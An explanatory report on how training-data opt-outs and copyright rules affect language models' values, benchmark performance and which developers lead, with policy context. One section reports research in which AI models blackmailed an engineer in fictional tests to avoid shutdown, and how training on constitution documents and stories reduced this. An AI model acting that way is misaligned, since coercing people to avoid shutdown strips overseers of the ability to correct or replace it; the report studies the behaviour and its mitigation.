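Researchers gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score the possible one-word answers. The scores differed according to the model that each reward model was built on. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In one case, the same developer had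 used the same ranked answers to build a reward model on each, and the Llama version scored forms of "freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored forms of "love" highest.

The same difference appeared in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank early in training but was still there after about 77,000 ranked pairs, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 ranked pairs.

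So some differences between pretrained models survive identical preference training, but the experiment does not show that the corpus caused them. Llama and Gemma differ in their design and training methods as well as their text, and Christian and colleagues did not trace the preference for "freedom" or "love" to any particular documents. The models' makers had also already fine-tuned the versions used for retraining. And a preference between two pleasant words is very different from a judgement about a government or a law.

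The findings of Bhatia et al. and Christian et al. are compatible. Supervised fine-tuning can quickly change a model's answers to the kinds of questions its examples cover. Preference training often leaves older habits in place, especially if nobody chose the ranked answers to correct them. What a model learned in pretraining should therefore show most on subjects its developer did not think to cover.

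### When post-training does not cover a situation

Anthropic reached a similar view after investigating a problem with its own models. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 models did this mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In the tests, Claude was instead working as an agent with access to email and other tools, and it seemed to fall back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

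Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a different name, which is some evidence that part of its good behaviour was tied to the character Anthropic had trained.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on extra text that resembled pretraining documents. Some of it discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and some was stories about AIs behaving well. The stories did not mention blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers.

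This is good causal evidence that training text can change how a model behaves, even when the text contains no examples of the model answering anyone. It does not prove that science fiction caused the original problem, because good stories might improve behaviour whatever the cause. The tests also measured harmful actions by an AI agent, not moral or political opinions, and Anthropic was studying its own products.

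Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to those in their misbehaviour tests, in which the AI always behaved properly. The average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving that way, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

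Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training, the post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer wants, often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If Anthropic, one of the best-resourced developers, still has this problem, post-training probably does not erase everything the corpus contributes to a model's values.

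The same experiments suggest that a compliant developer who discovered that its model had become too sympathetic to some government could correct the problem with very little new text. Kutasov and colleagues used about 30 million tokens of stories in one experiment, which is 0.0002% of the 15 trillion tokens in Apertus's pretraining. Discovering the problem would be harder, since missing newspapers could affect judgements on thousands of local subjects that nobody has thought to test.

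### Removing text is a different experiment

None of these experiments removed the text that publishers have refused to let developers use. Waight and colleagues added text, as did Kutasov and colleagues. Christian and colleagues compared existing models, and the one trained only on text published before 1931 lacked nearly all modern text, not just text from sites that refuse crawlers.

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing the values of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the refused text. Fan and colleagues trained such pairs, but to measure performance. Comparing Apertus with a commercial model would not isolate the effect of respecting opt-outs, because the two also differ in size, design and post-training.

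Christian and colleagues cite experiments by O'Brien and others and by Chen and others in which filtering other kinds of text out of the pretraining data made models harder to misuse. The experimenters chose what to remove with a particular danger in mind. Publishers' refusals remove a mixture of politics, recipes, sport and science, so there is less reason to expect a clear effect on any one of a model's judgements.

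Removing some text on a subject may also have less effect than adding a lot of it, because other pages contain similar information. Suppose that 24% of the pages about a Chinese political subject repeat official wording, the highest rate that Waight and colleagues found for any keyword. If refusals removed none of those pages but a fifth of the others, the official share would rise to 28%, or to 39% if they removed half of the others. In the Llama 2 experiment, by contrast, a model whose training data had included almost no official text was trained on thousands of official articles in a row.

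A proper test would need at least three models with the same design, amount of training and post-training. One would train on the whole corpus, one on the corpus without the refused sites, and one on the corpus with an equal amount of text removed at random. The third would show whether any change came from which text was missing or just from having less of it. Researchers should train each model more than once, since models trained on the same corpus can give somewhat different answers. They could then ask all the models about politics and morals in several languages, before and after post-training.

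Opt-outs may lead models to favour governments that control the press, but this is an inference that no one has tested directly. Newspapers that need income would withdraw their articles while state media left theirs open. Official text would then make up more of the remaining training data, which would make models trained on it more favourable to the government.

Waight and colleagues suggest part of this inference, writing that state funding may help explain why state-owned outlets often have no paywall, and that open articles are more likely to end up in training data. But they did not measure paywalls or opt-outs, or track the share of official text in a corpus as newspapers withdrew. The high refusal rates of reputable news sites fit the inference, and the Llama 2 experiment shows that its last step is possible, though nobody has yet observed the whole sequence in one model.

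## What compliance costs in performance

The fourth premise is that leaving text out makes a model worse. How much worse depends heavily on which rule the developer follows. Dropping only the sites that refuse AI crawlers barely affects a small model's scores on general tests, though the model may lose some medical knowledge. Training only on openly licensed text hurts performance more, partly because there is much less of that text.

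### Two ways to measure the gap

The data compliance gap is the test score of a model trained on the whole corpus minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the restricted text. A positive gap means that compliance lowers the score. Fan and colleagues, who introduced the measure, note that the gap varies with the subject of the test, the design and size of the model, and the amount of training.

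The exact method is to train both models from scratch, which requires two full pretraining runs. Another method uses less compute and starts from one model trained only on compliant text. Fan and colleagues put copies of this model through a "cooldown", a final stretch of pretraining in which the parameters change less and less. One copy was trained on only compliant text, and the others also got some refused text. The result is only an approximation, but the method resembles a realistic case in which a developer licenses a publisher's archive late in training.

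### Removing the sites that refuse

Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that was refusing AI crawlers in January 2025. The corpus lost 8% of its tokens. Its mix shifted from news and science to personal blogs but otherwise hardly changed. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version of the corpus, original and filtered.

The compliant model averaged slightly higher than the non-compliant one across ten standard tests, 42.8 to 42.5, but only because of Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 on Winogrande and the non-compliant model scored 52.2; guessing would score 50. On the other nine tests, the non-compliant model averaged higher, 41.4 to 41.1. It was ahead on five, level on two and behind on two.

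The higher Winogrande score without newspapers may well be luck, since Fan and colleagues report only one model of each kind. It is also hard to see why deleting newspapers would make a model better at working out what a sentence refers to. The gap is close to zero whether or not Winogrande is included.

Some of these tests were too hard for models this small, so they could not reveal a gap. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, and both models got about 20% right, no better than guessing.

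On some more specialised questions, the compliant model was worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims falsified to fool a language model. Fan and colleagues think newspapers may help models resist false claims. If so, compliance would weaken a model in an area where data from reputable news sites, which often refuse crawlers, would help most.

But removing many more newspapers did little harm. In a third version of the corpus, Fan and colleagues also deleted the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens. The average score hardly changed, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute this to republished articles and to other sources with the same facts. The experiment therefore shows the effect of newspapers refusing while other sites go on copying them, but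 not the effect of removing the journalism from the corpus altogether.

#### The medical gap

Compliance lowered performance most clearly in medicine. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, a model whose cooldown data included medical sites that had opted out scored 63.0 on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research knowledge, compared with 61.4 for the fully compliant model. On a second set of health and science questions, the scores were 46.9 and 44.5, respectively. Adding news sites or mathematics and science sites that had opted out produced no consistent gain.

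This evidence is fairly weak. PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions. When Fan and colleagues ran the same comparison with only 100 billion tokens of training, the medical text did not help on PubMedQA (57.0 against 57.4). The medical sites contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for the mathematics and science sites. News and science may have shown no gain because there was so little text.

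A developer could also close part of the medical gap without ignoring anyone's copyright. BioMed Central, one of the refusing medical sites, publishes its research papers under open licences. Public archives hold copies of many such papers, so a developer can train on them without using the publisher's website.

### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*. Like Common Corpus, their eight-terabyte collection contains only works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. They left out text written by language models. They also left out sources whose licences they did not trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant.

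To measure the loss in performance, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, using the same recipe each time. Models trained on FineWeb, which is ordinary web text, scored 43.7 on average, compared with 40.8 for the filtered Common Pile and 37.6 for Common Corpus. So the strict rule lowered the score by about three points, while Fan and colleagues found a gap of roughly zero for opt-outs, although the two groups used somewhat different tests.

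The loss was uneven across benchmarks. The openly licensed model did as well as the FineWeb model on school and university exam questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 39.9 and the FineWeb model scored 48.2. Kandpal and colleagues cite research finding that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, and the Common Pile has little of these.

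Obeying opt-outs raises the share of personal blogs in a corpus, while requiring open licences removes nearly all of them. The two rules can also treat the same text differently. Fan and colleagues removed the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange because it disallows AI crawlers. But its users' posts carry an open licence, and those posts make up 13% of the text that Kandpal and colleagues used to train their larger models.

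#### The Comma models

Those larger models, called Comma, have 7 billion parameters. When trained on 1 trillion tokens, Comma averaged 54.7 on eleven tests. Five models of the same size, given the same amount of training on unlicensed text, scored between 48.6 and 54.5. One of them, Meta's first Llama, scored 53.4.

Comma's narrow lead comes from two programming tests. Without them it averages 58.9, about a point behind four of the five models it was compared with. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 at 55.8 and behind an early DeepSeek model at 58.8. Openly licensed text was therefore good enough in 2025 to train models that matched small models from a year or two earlier.

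Newer models score far higher than the first Comma. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, from 2025, scored 71.3 on the same tests. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the openly licensed text is, but it does show how little of that text there is. The filtered corpus has about 460 billion distinct tokens, based on the sizes that Kandpal and colleagues report. They already had to repeat many sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. Reaching 36 trillion would take nearly 80 passes through the corpus, and a model learns less from each repetition than from the one before.

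### Opt-outs at full scale

Apertus shows what a developer can achieve at a much larger scale while obeying opt-outs. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, released in October 2026. The team trained the original models further, the smaller one on about 4 trillion more tokens, and taught them to handle images and sound. It still applied opt-outs to old crawls. The table gives average scores for small models before post-training. OLMo 3 is a fully open American model, meaning its developer publishes the training data as well as the parameters.

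| Type of test | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 66.9 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.6 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
| Several languages | 50.3 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

Llama 3.1 is probably the fairest comparison for the first Apertus. Meta also trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, but was much less careful about data rights. Apertus still scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 on factual questions and much higher across languages, which suggests that opt-outs don't seriously damage a model's knowledge.

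The first Apertus was much worse at reasoning, mathematics and code. The new version gained 19 points on these tasks under the same data rules and overtook Llama 3.1, so opt-outs were probably not the main cause of the weakness. Other choices about data can matter more than opt-outs. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested different data mixtures on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing 30% of the text with a better-filtered educational dataset raised its average on English tests by about one point.

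Apertus is far behind Qwen3.5, a current open-weight model of about the same size, with a gap of nearly 17 points on factual knowledge. Compliance cannot explain much of this, because Llama 3.1 is just as far behind. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 47.3 on factual questions, while a version of OLMo 3 less than half its size scored 51.5 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 67.7. After post-training, though, the smaller Apertus 1.5 followed instructions better than every other model of its class in the comparison, including Qwen3.5.

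The Apertus team also tried to stop its models from reproducing their training text. During the original pretraining, the software skipped about 2% of tokens when it scored the model's predictions, which makes it harder for a model to learn a long passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this prevented verbatim recall even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times, without lowering its test scores. If other courts follow the Munich ruling on memorised lyrics, developers could reduce their legal risk this way with little loss of performance.

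### Norwegian books and newspapers

The results for English may not hold for languages with much less text. Before deciding how to compensate authors, Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much publishers' works were worth to AI developers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

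The basic corpus had 40 billion words from the web, government reports, out-of-copyright works and similar sources. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, adding 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control, and more foreign text to keep the balance of languages. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps and tested both on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

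The model with the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average. To find out which works helped, the researchers took the basic model and trained it further on one type of text at a time:

| Text added to the basic model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

These figures probably exaggerate the value of the newspapers. Each model in the table had about 16% more training than the basic model, and no comparison model had the same extra training on ordinary text. The 6.73% result doesn't have this problem, but the extended corpus was also twice as large, so its model was trained on fewer repeats of the same pages. Some of that gain may come from having more text of any kind. Training on fiction lowered scores but made the model's writing more varied, and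 few of the tasks rewarded good writing.

Even so, Norwegian newspapers appear to have been much more useful than English-language ones were in Fan and colleagues' study. One likely reason is quantity. The library has digitised about 85% of all newspapers ever published in Norway, and they supplied 9 billion words, which is a lot compared with a basic corpus of 40 billion. Another likely reason is that Norwegian newspapers are harder to replace. Websites around the world copy and discuss New York Times articles, but few repeat what a local Norwegian paper reported.

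The advantage almost disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. They suggest that a heavily trained model gains less from new text, or that Mistral's developers had already used similar material. Post-training on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap. A company adapting a strong existing model to Norwegian would therefore lose much less performance by leaving out the newspapers than one building a Norwegian model from scratch.

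### Pirated books in commercial models

Commercial developers don't release pairs of models trained with and without restricted text, so researchers have to estimate the effect of that text indirectly. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train its first Llama model. They took up to 100 passages from each book, hid a name in each passage and asked commercial and open-weight models to fill it in.

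Simply comparing answers about books in Books3 with answers about other books would be misleading, because the books in Books3 might also be better known. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on accidental differences in how well the collection covers each publication year. Nearly 14% of its books date from 2013 and 2014, and very few came out after 2020, probably because of when the pirate site behind it was most active. They used each book's publication year to predict whether it was in Books3, then tested whether questions about books from well-covered years got better answers.

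A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by an estimated 21% to 23% for two GPT models and by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama 3.1. These are relative increases, and for the GPT models they amount to between two and three percentage points on an average of 11% or 12%. The effect was larger for less popular books, whose contents are less likely to appear in reviews and quotations.

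In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag argues that the headline figure is an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The second objection is clearly right, since a customer who wants help with a contract doesn't care whether the model can name a minor character in a novel. Using publication years is also a problem, because a book from 2013 has had much longer than one from 2022 to attract discussion online, and other pirate libraries may have good coverage of the same years as Books3. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for popularity on the review site Goodreads, but that solves only part of the problem.

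Their estimates are better evidence about models' knowledge of particular books than about their general ability. If the estimates are roughly right, commercial models learned details from full texts that they had not learned from summaries and reviews.

### Why larger models may differ

Fan and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to models much larger than theirs. There are good reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller gap in the most capable models.

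Large models retain more rare details, so removing training data can hurt them more. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. Their non-compliant model answered 28.9% correctly and their compliant model 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without being given the articles. Removing the Times from training data can't do much harm to a model that learned almost nothing from it, but it might do much more to a model like GPT-4o.

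Results for books also depend on model size. Jia and Nagaraj found an effect of Books3 on the larger Llama 3.1 model but not on the 8-billion-parameter one. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), the measure of memorisation for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rises from 7% for the smallest Llama 2 to 71% for the largest, but for *Nixon in China*, a more obscure book, it stays below 1% for both.

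Fan and colleagues also had more text than they needed. Their compliant corpus had about 4.5 trillion tokens, and the models they trained from scratch used 100 billion. The experiment therefore tested only a change in the mix of text. A developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would also have less text if it complied. For illustration, if the part of a model's error due to limited text is proportional to D^−0.3, where D is the number of distinct tokens, losing 8% of the text would increase that part by about 2.5%, and losing half would increase it by 23%.

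Other evidence suggests that the gap could shrink. Despite the medical result, the gap in Fan and colleagues' tests of factual knowledge was generally less noticeable after training on 1.7 trillion tokens than after 100 billion. The Norwegian gap narrowed with a stronger starting model and with post-training. A large developer can also license the text it most needs or have its chatbot look up an article while answering. Much of what customers pay for, such as programming, depends little on newspapers.

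A compliant frontier model would probably reason and program about as well as a non-compliant one, but do worse on details that only a few publishers report. No developer appears to have published a comparison at frontier scale.

### If more sites refuse

The near-zero performance gap applies to the web as it was in January 2025, when refusals had been rising quickly since 2023. Fan and colleagues now list more than 487,000 English-language domains that restrict AI crawlers, and more than 333,000 in other languages. Further refusals could reduce performance more than the early ones did, because they also remove pages that could have substituted for those already withheld.

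Suppose a fact appears on k separate pages, and each page has the same independent chance r of being withheld. The fact disappears from the corpus only if all k pages are withheld, which has probability rᵏ. When r is 8%, a fact on three pages disappears in about one case in 2,000. When r is 50%, it disappears in one case in eight, so a roughly sixfold increase in withholding makes the loss about 240 times as likely.

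Real refusals are correlated, which makes matters worse. If the only three newspapers that cover a town council belong to the same company, one decision can remove all three. The same is true of specialist medical publishers. Such losses would hardly affect scores on general tests, because these mostly cover things that thousands of pages explain.

Research on the gap can lead to more refusals. After de la Rosa and colleagues told their partners how useful the newspapers had been, some Norwegian rights holders demanded a new reading of the agreements, even for the basic corpus. The researchers had to withhold the models they had planned to release. They removed about 1 billion words of newspaper text and trained replacements, which performed as well as the originals.

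## Whether data rules decide which developers lead

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the United States would lose the AI race to China if American developers could no longer train on copyrighted work without permission. The Justice Department made a milder version of the argument in court in September 2026. Both arguments rely on the fifth premise, that the burden of compliance affects which developers lead. Whether a loss of performance changes who leads depends on how customers react and how else the developers differ.

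### OpenAI's warning

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan it was preparing, and wrote that Chinese developers benefit from "copyright arbitrage". American statutes do not clearly protect AI training, and the EU lets copyright owners withdraw their work from it. He argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to respect either system and probably have the same data already, so restrictions slow American companies down and do little for authors. He concluded that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American ones lose fair use.

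Lehane was broadly right about enforcement, since no copyright owner in China is known to have won a large award. But "unfettered" is an exaggeration, because Chinese developers have to filter out political text that American developers can keep. His conclusion also depends on how much worse a model would be without the restricted data, which he did not estimate.

Lehane's own submission gives a reason to expect that losing a little data would have little effect. One of its principles is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Suppose, for simplicity, that data were the only resource. A developer that lost 8% of it, as Apertus did with its English text, would then give up 3.6% of the gain from a tenfold increase in data. Losing half would give up 30% of that gain. Going from Apertus's 15 trillion tokens to the 460 billion in the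 filtered Common Pile would lose about one and a half times that gain. This is only a rule of thumb, and it treats all text as equally useful. But it suggests that Lehane's warning makes much more sense for a rule that requires permission for everything than for the European opt-out, which he also criticised.

Lehane complained that under the opt-out, developers cannot predict which data they will be able to use, and that small companies with limited budgets suffer most. He asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American companies, and to take sides in lawsuits where it saw important principles at risk.

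### The Justice Department's filing

The government took OpenAI's side eighteen months later. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, Department of Justice lawyers asked the New York court to treat training as fair use. They argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. Perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, they added, which would give those companies an "oligopoly" on training. They argued that most of the money would go to "legacy media outlets", because these have published the most. Without such fees, they wrote, AI could help small publishers compete and point readers to dissenting sources.

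The Department of Justice was more cautious than OpenAI. In a footnote, it took no position on whether licensing would be feasible or whether required licences would threaten the American industry's existence. It wrote only that they would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. Like Lehane, it did not estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

The filing describes two shifts in the market. American companies might lose customers to Chinese ones, and small American companies might lose them to large ones. A licensing rule could cause both, and OpenAI would then face stronger competition from Moonshot and weaker competition from start-ups. Only the first shift fits the claim that compliant developers lose out, because the large companies that gain from the second would be paying for their licences.

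The filing also omits the liability that has cost American developers the most. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* notes that the government addressed only the use of works in training, not how developers acquire and store them. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was over pirated copies, so developers would still face that risk even if a court accepted everything in the filing.

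Judge Stein does not have to follow the filing, and it is unclear how much of the government supported it. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that it surprised key agencies. The Copyright Office had taken a more cautious view in May 2025. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the office thought fair use would depend on facts such as where a developer got the works and whether licences were available. The administration tried to remove the office's head soon afterwards.

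### Replies from publishers, authors and a scholar

PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that five news publishers, including The New York Times, asked the court to give the filing "no weight at all". They objected that the government had written it before seeing the parties' evidence. On competition, they argued that licence fees are small compared with what AI developers spend, and that licences already exist.

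A Times spokesperson also told Richer (2026), in *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, that letting companies take articles without paying would undermine the human writing that AI needs. If newspapers closed because they weren't paid, developers everywhere would have less new reporting to train on. Permissive rules would then become less valuable over time, although a single developer that refused to pay would still save money.

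Other replies rejected the comparison with China. Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) quotes editorials that said protecting creators' rights is precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China. More than 400 film-makers, actors, writers and musicians also wrote to the White House that month, urging it not to weaken copyright for the sake of AI leadership. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,000 American publishers, asked for voluntary licensing, according to Columbia Journalism Review. These arguments concern fairness and national character more than market share, so someone could accept them and still expect Chinese developers to gain.

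The law professor Sag mostly agrees with the Justice Department. He thinks licences work for a few concentrated sources, such as Reddit, but that no market will ever cover the trillions of tokens in a large corpus. He has argued for more than a decade that this kind of copying is fair use, so he is not a neutral observer, but he thinks the department's filing separates training from output too categorically. If a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels reliably produced new Harry Potter stories, he thinks that would be evidence of why its developer had copied the books.

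Sag and the publishers may both be right about licences. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, less than a thousandth of the more than $90 billion in capital spending that its parent company, Alphabet, expected for 2025. A start-up with $10 million could not pay that fee. But even Google could not negotiate with the owner of every blog it crawls, however much it spent. If the law required a licence for everything, large companies would probably be hurt most by losing the text they could not license, and small ones by the fees.

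A collective licence, under which one body collects payments for many owners, could reduce both problems. The Copyright Office suggested considering such schemes if gaps in the licensing market persist. India's proposed compulsory licence would go further, since owners could not refuse to license their work.

### A simple model of market share

A little arithmetic shows what the competition argument needs. Let *s* be the share of use that goes to compliant developers' models. The odds are *s*/(1 − *s*), so a share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the logarithm of the odds changes each year by −*kp*, where *p* is the compliant models' performance penalty in points and *k* is how readily customers respond to it. Starting from 80%, the odds after *t* years are

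*s*/(1 − *s*) = 4*e*^(−*kpt*)

If *k* is 0.05, each point of penalty reduces the odds by about 5% a year. The table gives the compliant developers' share after five years for three values of *k*.

| Performance penalty | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.05 | *k* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 79.8% | 78.8% | 74.8% |
| 3 points | 77.5% | 65.4% | 16.6% |
| 10 points | 70.8% | 24.7% | Under 0.1% |

The values of *k* are invented, so the table shows only how the outcome depends on *k* and the size of the penalty, and is not a forecast. If the penalty is 0.3 points, compliant developers keep most of their customers even if those customers are quite quick to leave. If it is three points, roughly what small models lost under a strict open-licence rule, the outcome could be almost anything, because nobody has measured *k*.

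Customers probably also differ in how much they respond to small differences in performance. A company that uses AI to write software may switch over a small difference in programming scores, while someone who asks for recipes may never notice it. In the model, customers keep leaving for as long as the penalty lasts. If only the programmers care, the decline would stop once they had left.

The calculation also leaves out every other difference between developers. If better chips or algorithms put compliant developers *g* points ahead, their net penalty is *p* − *g*. With *k* at 0.05, *p* at 3 and *g* at 10, their share rises from 80% to 95.8% in five years. They can therefore keep the lead despite the penalty.

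### Who leads now

The current ranking suggests that American developers have such an advantage. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on one index as of 3 December. For each leading open-weight model, he calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Model | Developer | Type | Score | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
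| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 368 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open-weight | 337 | 93 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open-weight | 323 | 177 days |

Anthropic leads even though it paid the largest known copyright settlement and signed the copyright chapter of the European code. Amazon, which has the best American open-weight model, also signed the chapter. Meta and xAI rejected it, and neither holds any of these leading positions. However, signing does not prove that a company dropped much text from its training data.

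The ranking of open-weight models is more favourable to OpenAI's argument, because China leads by about three months. But Amazon and Moonshot both chose to publish their weights, and American companies keep many of their best models closed. A comparison limited to open-weight models therefore reflects companies' decisions about publishing weights as much as their ability to build models.

Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot see the private questions in advance, so public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the lead than they are.

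On Raschka's index, the best available score rose by about 31 points in the 93 days that separate Kimi from the lead. If nothing else changed, data rules would have to set Anthropic back about three months to bring its model level with Kimi. No one has measured how complying with data rules affects scores on this index. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be further ahead.

The ranking is still a weak test of Lehane's warning, which was about a future in which American companies had lost fair use, and so far they have not. American export controls also limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which could hide an advantage in data. Distillation, on the other hand, may make Chinese developers look stronger than their own data and computers would allow. The ranking does show that the existing difference in enforcement has not been enough to put Chinese developers ahead.

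People also choose models by price, not only by test scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. Many customers would accept that trade-off. A developer that raises its prices to cover licence fees could therefore lose customers even if its model were as good as its competitors'.

### How much data matters beside computing power and algorithms

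Evidence from Anthropic suggests that training methods can matter more than modest differences in a model's training data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. A lower loss means better predictions.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can account for gains like these.

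Opt-outs mainly remove text from pretraining. Reinforcement learning often uses problems whose answers software can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and newspapers supply few of those. A developer that complies with opt-outs could therefore overtake a rival that had more text if its reinforcement learning were better.

Kaplan also says rapid progress in algorithms let Anthropic train most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to more efficient training methods, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

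None of this evidence shows how much data contributes on its own. Reinforcement learning improves a model that has already learned most of what it knows from text, and it is a poor way to teach facts such as the history of a small town. Estimates of algorithmic progress can also include gains from better ways to select or generate training text. The companies measure pretraining loss on different datasets, so we can't tell from their loss curves whose corpus is better. But if a change in training methods can add ten points without any improvement in pretraining, losing 8% of a corpus seems unlikely to decide which developers lead.

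### What might help compliant developers

A large market can make foreign companies obey its rules, so even if strict rules burden only the companies that obey them, as Lehane assumed, that burden can reach foreign companies. Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), argues that companies often apply European standards everywhere when they cannot afford to leave Europe and a separate European product would be expensive. A large model fits the second condition well, because training a European version from scratch would mean paying for most of the work twice.

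The EU tried to use this power in Recital 106 of the AI Act, which is meant to cover training done abroad. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes the recital as drafted to stop what the American government now supports. If the rule worked, Moonshot would have to respect opt-outs in order to sell in Europe, as Anthropic does.

However, the recital's legal force is doubtful, and the Commission can more easily collect a fine from a company with European offices than from one without them. It also has little control over weights that Europeans can download. The rule may therefore bind American companies that sell a lot in Europe much more tightly than Chinese ones that publish their models, which would worsen the imbalance it was meant to prevent.

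Some customers also prefer a developer that can protect them from lawsuits. Adobe sold its Firefly image generator to businesses partly by saying it had trained the model on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. GPT-NL's developers are aiming for a similar market.

A company can sell legal safety without removing any data from its training set. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise, under certain conditions, to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. These promises work like insurance, which a rich company can offer more convincingly than a start-up. Demand for legal safety should therefore favour companies with money and lawyers, whether or not their training data carries the least legal risk.

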